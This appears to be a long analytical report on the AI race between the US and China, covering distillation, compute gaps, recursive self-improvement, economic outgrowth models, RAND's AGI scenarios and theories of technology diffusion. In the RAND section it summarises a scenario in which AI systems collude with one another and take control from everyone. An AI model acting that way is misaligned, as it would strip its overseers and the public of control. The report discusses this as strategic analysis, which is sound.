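Distillation helps followers almost by definition, since the leaders have no better model to learn from. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them. American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Through distillation, the follower gets many of the resulting skills without spending compute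 on the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distilled models do better on the narrow skills they have copied than on broad knowledge, and the follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning.

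### What the compute gap implies

The lag that a compute gap should produce can be worked out with one formula. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has R times as much of it as the follower, and that both sides' effective compute grows g-fold each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold, so g^t = R, where t is the time in years. Solving for t gives:

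lag = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, counting the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. Those figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year.

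The observed lag between American and Chinese labs is only about 6.5 months. At the same growth rate, effective compute grows fourfold in that time. Chinese labs therefore perform as if they had a quarter of the American labs' compute, although they have a sixteenth. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which by this estimate helps Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips would.

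The estimate is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. IFP had only a few distillation experiments to check it against, such as DeepSeek's, and the result depends heavily on which compute ratio is used. America's and China's shares of world compute, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, give a ratio of only about five. The formula then predicts a lag of about 7.5 months, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. Comparing individual labs makes more sense, since each lab trains its models with the chips it has.

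ChinaTalk also argues that followers gain from more than distillation. It prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply, and already knows which ideas work.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds only about three and a quarter months. America's enormous spending on data centres therefore extends its lead by less than one might expect, and halving its compute advantage would shorten that lead by only about three and a quarter months.

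A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute would be less than four months behind, but the leader's models would be just as far ahead as if growth were slower.

### The dispute over distillation

LawAI recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September Anthropic was accusing five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

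Distillation is legal and common. OpenAI sells tools for it, and the White House has called it vital to open models. CNAS (2026) calls it "adversarial" when a developer gains unauthorized access at scale to build models for a foreign adversary or entities it controls.

Chinese officials have disputed the charge on those grounds. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has extended an old narrative about Chinese theft to distillation, and predicts that the accusation will be used to justify new controls on models and algorithms.

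The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to blaming a whole country for what three labs did. At least one large company, ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling outside models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, ordered the ban, reportedly to avoid trouble with the White House. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he also argued that imitation would help ByteDance close the gap but make it hard to overtake anyone.

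Most of the figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, which is both the alleged victim and a competitor. Reuters found separate evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. They show that distilling American models is now mainstream in Chinese industry, but mainly to make small, cheap models. They don't show how much of the leading Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

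### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three competing models had been released less than two months earlier.

But scaling01 noted that Moonshot had chosen the benchmarks. Two-thirds of them tested vision or acting as an agent. None tested cyber or biological skills, and few included serious mathematics. On an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis that leans towards everyday usefulness, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. From the first results, scaling01 calculated a provisional score of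 155.5 on Epoch's index, which meant a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The American and British governments tested Kimi K3 together and concluded that it was probably closer to six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. The White House alleged that Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and with data taken illicitly from American labs. China's embassy called these accusations "entirely unfounded", Live Trading News reports.

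Kimi K3 is free to download, but few people can run it. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. On the Artificial Analysis index in September, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. A ministry or small firm that wants to run a model on its own machines is therefore further behind the leading models than the usual four months.

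Even so, a model that is months behind can still do damage, because an attacker only needs one good enough to beat the victim's defences. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Can policy lengthen the lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the lag is short because the US government allows it to be. In one of its two scenarios, the government stops chip smuggling, cuts off China's access to rented chips abroad and suppresses distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't get comparable models until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the government does little, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. They also spread through poorer countries because they are cheap, which gives Beijing influence over the economies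 that depend on them.

IFP's numbers support only the low end of Anthropic's range. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. At 13-fold yearly growth, that ratio gives an 11-month lead if distillation stops completely. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of about 170. Anthropic also expects the lead to grow because the best models will increasingly help to build their successors.

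Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, because its closed models compete with much cheaper Chinese ones. GLM-5.2, for instance, cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5. Anthropic's argument could still be right, and the company has acted on it by adding defences against distillation that may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

Those defences are a partial test of the theory. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around the barriers. Resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skills, because customers have to see the code the model writes and the actions it takes.

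If distillation were equivalent to doubling compute rather than quadrupling it, the formula would give a lag of nearly ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months. It also reports scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In September, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader.

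Some of that change comes from new tests in the index. The US also tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it was short of chips. It will be hard to separate the effects of these measures.

### Will Chinese firms keep releasing weights?

Chinese labs could stay close behind the leaders and still stop releasing their models' weights, because open weights have won them users but little revenue. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese models with open weights. But closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

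Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and Anthropic sees a general move in that direction. But firms can change course, as Baidu did when it gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success. Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of their best models in 2026, despite strong commercial reasons to hesitate. A lab that cannot match the leaders' products may still gain more from having its models widely used than from charging for a weaker product.

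If the Chinese labs stopped releasing open weights, the lag between China and the United States might not change, but countries that rely on open weights would lose their main supplier. American alternatives exist, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, well below Kimi K2.6's 151.6. The models people had already downloaded would fall another month behind the leading models each month, until somebody released a better open model.

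## Could a small lead grow into lasting dominance?

Followers match the leading AI models within months. This limits the leader's power only if a few months' lead doesn't become much more valuable than it is today. It could become more valuable if AI systems speed up AI research, because the leader could then gain more in those months than its rivals could ever make up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of such a process a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could impose its will on all its rivals combined. Even a monopoly on nuclear weapons fell far short of this, since the United States had one from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

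The usual proposed route to a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A model can do this without rewriting itself. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* explains that it can write code, design experiments or check results for the people building the next model. The next model is then better at research, so the one after that arrives sooner or improves by more. A company that starts this loop six months before its rivals has better AI for research than they do for as long as the loop runs.

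### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose an AI developer's capability is measured as something that can double, such as the amount of research its models do in a day. If each developer's capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, times as capable as a follower seven months behind. That ratio stays constant as long as the lag and the doubling time don't change.

Now suppose growth itself keeps speeding up towards some date T:

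x = 1 / (T − t)

At T the formula gives infinity, which no real quantity reaches, so the curve can only hold until some limit stops it. Before then, x doubles each time the remaining time halves. Ten years before T, the next doubling takes five years and the one after it two and a half. If the follower is on the same curve but L behind, the leader's advantage is:

ratio = 1 + L / (T − t)

| Time left until T | Leader's advantage if x doubles yearly | Leader's advantage if growth speeds up towards T |
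|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 1.5 | 8 |
| 1 week | 1.5 | 31 |

Until about 14 months before T, the leader's advantage is smaller on the accelerating curve than under steady doubling, so a modest gap today is not evidence against a runaway lead later.

Growth could also speed up once and then settle at the new rate. If the doubling time fell from a year to three months, a seven-month lead would go from a 1.5-to-1 advantage to a 5-to-1 advantage. That would be serious, but it would not keep growing.

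Even a rapidly growing lead ends after the leader reaches the limits of the technology, because the follower reaches them seven months later. To dominate permanently, the leader would have to use those months to gain something that followers cannot take back, such as control of territory or of the world's chip factories.

### What decides the curve

The curves differ in how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. One equation covers them all:

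speed of improvement = x^p

If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If p is 2, doubling capability quadruples the speed, and growth follows the curve that rises without limit as time approaches T. When a follower trails by a fixed delay, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows without limit if p is above 1 and shrinks towards 1 if p is below 1.

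Better AI researchers push p up, while harder remaining problems and chip shortages push it down. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the upward push will be enormous. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better training algorithms make that compute three times as effective, and that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. Together, these gains improve the best models as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year.

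MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research work AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. If AI's total is now a hundredth of the human total and grows 25-fold a year, it would overtake the human total in about 17 months. They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow experiments. Governments would make decisions no faster than they do now. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Because decisions made at that pace could be hard to reverse, they want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip production among themselves before progress accelerates,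 and to keep frontier AI available to many parties.

Their argument makes a burst of rapid progress plausible, but it doesn't show whether p stays above 1. A large one-off increase in research effort could produce a decade of very fast growth, which would then slow as the easier discoveries run out.

### How much AI research AI can do

AI writes most of the code at leading companies, but research also requires deciding which experiments are worth the chip time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models do this with eight research tasks they wrote, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same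 limits and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would reach the same score in less than half the chip time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

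Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but improvement in the quality of their final results did not accelerate in the same way. That quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023 to 2026.

The doubling time greatly affects how far behind followers are. With a three-month doubling time, the observed lag of 6.5 months between American and Chinese labs would make the leader's AI researchers about 4.5 times as good as the follower's, compared with only 1.4 times as good with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

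TasteVal's tasks were also tidier than most real research because the models could always check their score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one chip may just be too little for invention.

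TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers would agree about 77 percent of the time.

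Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up of the company's AI research overall. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that the company left entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

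DeepMind also tracks its models on an internal index of 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and compute.

About six weeks later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave self-improvement much more credit. He told the Financial Times that it was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not explain how. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier and denied that anything had changed suddenly.

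Both accounts could be true. DeepMind released more models after Argon, and AI can do much of the work on a new model without making it arrive sooner. The October report includes measurements, so it is better evidence for the period it covers, but it offers little evidence about the following year. iXBT also cites a Gladstone AI report in which staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months.

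Longer records show that progress has sped up at least once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at one steady rate for two years, then almost twice as fast from April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Each extra point on that index multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by a constant factor, so a steady rise in points is already exponential growth in those odds. TasteVal's efficiency trend also changes once from a steady rate to a faster one, in December 2025. Growth towards a date T would keep speeding up, and neither record is long enough to show that.

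### Chips, harder problems and leaks

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23 percent, Playtech reports, but training time fell by only about 1 percent. This implies that the piece took up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

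The need to run experiments could hold back AI research in the same way. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, accepted that automation would otherwise meet "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks", in a passage that *TastyBench* quotes. The counterargument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. On TasteVal's measure, making a researcher twice as efficient helps as much as making the chips twice as fast.

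Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because the trend was measured on single chips and may not hold for experiments on many thousands.

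A chip shortage would slow a runaway lead, but it wouldn't help most followers. The United States has 72 percent of the compute, which gives it an advantage if progress depends on compute.

Diminishing returns are a harder objection to answer. The best submissions in TasteVal combined or adapted known methods, and useful combinations may eventually become scarce. If each doubling of capability then takes more than twice as much research, p falls below 1 and the leader's advantage shrinks, however good its AI researchers are. Nobody has measured p for AI research done mainly by AI, because no company has yet reported working that way.

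Followers can also copy what the leader finds, as several labs did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replies that leaks will stop once AI does the research. The commenter argues that no human employee will then know the important secrets, human spies will have nowhere to work, and a company can stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it can stop an industry of people.

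That reply is more convincing for spying and leaks by employees than for distillation, which requires only access to the model's answers. A company can prevent distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it then loses the revenue that pays for its chips. A government could replace that revenue, or the company could sell a weaker model and use the stronger one for research.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

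A country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone, if its economy grew far larger than all others combined. The research organisation Forethought examined whether AI could make that possible.

Ordinary growth does not have this effect. If two economies both double every 30 years, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots can do most work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. Forethought represents this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

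Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/1,800, so the larger initially grows at 3.3 percent a year and the smaller at 2.2 percent. After 15 years their outputs are 120 and 60. After 27 years they are 600 and 100, and after 29 years they are 1,800 and about 113. The larger economy's share of their combined output has then risen from 60 to 94 percent. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

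A country could reach the same position without accelerating growth, if it grew much faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose the invented country of Northland produces 26 percent of world output and grows 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 5 percent. The ratio of Northland's output to everyone else's starts at 26/74, or 0.35, and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or 1.238, each year. A 90 percent share means a ratio of 9, which is 25.6 times the starting ratio:

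years = log(25.6) / log(1.238) ≈ 15

Northland produces more than half of the world's output after about five years. By year 15, the other countries are twice as rich as they were, but together they produce only a tenth of the world's output.

The result depends on the other countries growing slowly for all 15 years. It changes completely if they get the same technology soon afterwards.

| Growth in the rest of the world | Northland's share of world output |
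|---|---|
| 5 percent a year throughout | 90 percent after 15 years |
| 20 percent a year throughout | 90 percent after about 40 years |
| 5 percent for three years, then 30 percent | Levels off at 40 percent |
| 5 percent for seven months, then 30 percent | Levels off at about 28 percent |

A delay like the current one between American and Chinese models would therefore add only two or three points to Northland's share. To dominate, Northland would have to stop the technology from spreading for years.

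Trade makes it harder for a small lead to grow into lasting dominance. Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so in Forethought's model a country with 25 percent of world output, about the US share, would fall behind a bloc of all the others. It would need more than half of world output before it could stay ahead without trading with them. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure makes sense if the ratio of US output to everyone else's is what rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could stop trading with the rest sooner than any single country could.

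No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would struggle to replace ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have its larger share of world output, and it would soon recover if its economy doubled every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

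Forethought is least sure about the spread of technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many such sales, against the wishes of its own companies. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks an American-led bloc that extended today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries would be the most likely to try.

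New resources, such as those in space, could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others caught up technologically. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources in space, unless the first to arrive can take them all.

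Forethought deliberately leaves military interference out of its analysis, although rivals might well sabotage a country they expected to dominate them. In the Northland example, rivals would have about five years to do so before Northland produced more than all of them combined.

One company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the firm's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Forethought earlier estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AI matches human workers, though it now thinks faster growth is more plausible. At one doubling a year, a firm with a seven-month lead in factories would have only 1.5 times its rival's capacity,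 even if the same lead in software gave it a much larger advantage.

### RAND's eight scenarios

A lead can have very different results depending on who holds it and how they use it. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by who gains. They interviewed 26 experts to test and revise the scenarios.

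| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of AI development because the technology favours attackers. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains because its government can put AI to work quickly and suppress the unrest that follows. In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush ahead with poor safeguards until their AI systems cooperate with one another and take control from everyone. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the Chinese government fears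 permanent inferiority and threatens or uses force, perhaps against Taiwan, before the American lead becomes irreversible.

Close races also end in different ways. In the first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict the supply of chips, so their lead over China widens. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up roughly equal, which counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its present advantage. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap enough for criminals and political radicals to use, and all states lose power. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers secretly break.

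Having many AI developers can therefore lead to concentrated power among states, and a single leading group of companies can leave every state weaker. The sorting is sometimes imprecise. In Authoritarian Advantage, for example, China's advantage comes mostly from using AI widely, and it isn't obvious that China needs to be the only country that can build it.

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios for their large consequences and did not estimate how likely they are. All eight assume that AGI is possible and would be transformative. They also assume that governments would notice its arrival. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) questions that assumption. If AGI emerges gradually or in secret, Washington and Beijing may not know which of them is ahead, and the leading state might not recognise its chance to dominate until that chance has passed.

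Another RAND paper argues that early adopters may suffer the worst accidents and disruption, and that countries that start later but manage the risks better could overtake them. That is plausible if the damage builds up over years, but it would do little to stop a leader that needed only a few months to secure lasting dominance.

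## Does the country with the best AI become the most powerful?

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses the aircraft carrier to show that a country can have a technology first and still gain less power from it than others do. Britain invented the carrier, but the Royal Navy's officers believed in battleships and at first used carrier planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and realized that a carrier could attack on its own as a mobile airfield.

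The same could happen with AI. The United States has the best models and most of the chips, but these add to its power only if its firms, government agencies and armed forces use them well.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In the leading-sector view, a country gains power by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Its firms earn monopoly profits until foreign competitors catch up, and those profits pay for further advances. The standard example is Germany's chemical industry in the late nineteenth century. If this view holds for AI, the country whose companies sell the best models and chips would gain the most power.

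Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most from it, whichever country invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries.

A rough calculation shows why that could be true. Suppose the AI companies of Northland, the invented country from earlier sections, earn foreign profits worth 2 percent of its national income. Its neighbour Southland has no AI companies, but its farms, banks and hospitals use AI well enough to add one percentage point a year to productivity growth. Southland's gain equals Northland's after two years and is five times as large after ten.

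Ding tests his argument on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses these cases. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held night lectures for working people, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery spread through many trades. A century later, Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries and made machine tools and interchangeable parts commonplace. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and, on the leading-sector view, should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and US productivity boomed in the 1990s.

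Ding attributes these outcomes to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that prepare large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a technology. He thinks the United States has the better skill infrastructure for AI, and that its politicians worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking to China. He calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

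The United States currently has good prospects under both theories. Their predictions would differ if China stayed a few months behind in models but used them in more factories, hospitals and offices. Ding would then expect China to gain, while a leading-sector theorist would still favor the United States.

### Objections to Ding

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, objects that nobody can use Ding's theory without knowing in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can estimate this early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is weaker for AI, which already has uses from programming to medicine.

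Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding's argument risks being circular. He doesn't specify which institutions spread a technology well, so he risks calling a country's institutions good simply because the technology spread there. Ding concedes that he has no precise recipe, but suggests that decentralised education systems may respond faster when employers need new skills. He would need to test that suggestion on a case whose outcome he didn't already know.

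Wei and Solingen also ask what happens when a country depends on foreign platforms. For AI, this may be the most serious gap in the theory. If every bank and hospital in Southland runs on Northland's models, Southland gets richer, but Northland also gains power over it because it can do more damage by cutting off access.

David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with America. It had too few people, and he puts even more weight on its culture, in which he includes its politics and its reluctance to reform the economy. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's income per person to match America's total output. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, since its GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China today. He also argues that a large, poor population absorbs resources that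 a government could otherwise use abroad, so a good measure of power should combine GDP with GDP per person.

Ding takes this measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. China has about 65 percent of American GDP and about 16 percent of American GDP per person, so its score is 0.65 × 0.16, or about a tenth of the American score. But Germany, with about a sixth of American GDP and two-thirds of American GDP per person, also scores about a tenth. A measure that ranks Germany level with China probably gives too little weight to size, so Kang has a point about population.

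### Turning technology into military power

Horowitz, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, has a similar theory for armed forces. In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. The amount of money depends on the price of the hardware and whether the technology also has commercial buyers. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a military considers its main task, or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

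An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation favours states that are already strong, but one that requires a lot can ruin them. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany overwhelmed the other two because it had worked out a better way to combine them.

Militaries can easily adopt AI that sorts through drone footage because it threatens nobody's career. They are more likely to resist replacing a few piloted jets with swarms of cheap aircraft, which would threaten many careers. Horowitz blames this kind of resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

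He describes two ways military AI might develop. If it grows out of commercial products, companies in many countries will copy it, and advanced militaries will have software of about the same quality. They will then compete on training, planning and the number of machines. Rich countries with few potential recruits, such as Australia and Canada, would benefit from replacing soldiers with machines. But some of the most valuable software, such as a system that coordinates a whole battle, may have no civilian equivalent and must withstand hacking and jamming. Few states could copy such software, so competition would stay among the leading powers.

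Today's best models came from companies with civilian customers, which supports the commercial scenario. But the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can make even a commercial product hard to get.

*Why China has not Caught up yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) gives further reasons to expect slow copying. Many scholars assumed that latecomers could save time and money by copying, but it argues that weapons have become so complex that a country now needs much of the inventor's own industrial experience to copy them. The paper compares Germany's race to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters.

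In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli lists mistakes that can destroy a modern aircraft, including impurities in a turbine blade and tiny errors in tightening a fastener. Stolen designs leave out much of what workers know from practice. China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines into its J-20 stealth fighter, which fits the Gillis' claim because they said only that copying was slow.

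The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments sign anti-proliferation treaties because the technology alone doesn't stop weapons from spreading. It adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, which lets countries buy weapons they can't copy.

AI models are much easier to copy than jet engines. A thief who gets a model's weights has the whole model, and it works as well on the thief's chips as on the owner's. Even without stealing, competitors are only months behind the leader. But an AI-guided fighter still needs an engine, radar and secure radio links, and the Gillis' argument applies to all of these. So the best model might spread quickly while the best weapon that uses it stays in a few countries.

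*Technological change and international relations* (Drezner, 2019) explains differences in who gains from a technology by the nature of the technology and by how far the public sector drives its development. High fixed costs, which a developer must pay before producing a working unit, keep most actors out. Public development gives governments more control over who gets the technology. Nuclear weapons were expensive and governments built them, so a handful of states gained, whereas private companies sell small drones so cheaply that almost anyone can have one.

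AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because private companies pay enormous fixed costs to train a frontier model, but the model then costs very little to use. Drezner's reasoning suggests that the power to make such models will stay with a few firms and the states that can regulate them, while the power to use them will spread widely.

Drezner also argues that world politics affects technology in return. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) supports him, finding that countries adopt new technologies faster when power among states is less concentrated, and that governments promote adoption when they worry about rising competition. If AI concentrated power in one country, other countries might therefore adopt it more slowly, which would prolong the leader's advantage.

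### Who uses AI so far

The United States trails many other countries in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 percent. Norway, Ireland and France are all near 48 percent. The United States is 21st with 31.3 percent, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026), and the world average is 17.8 percent.

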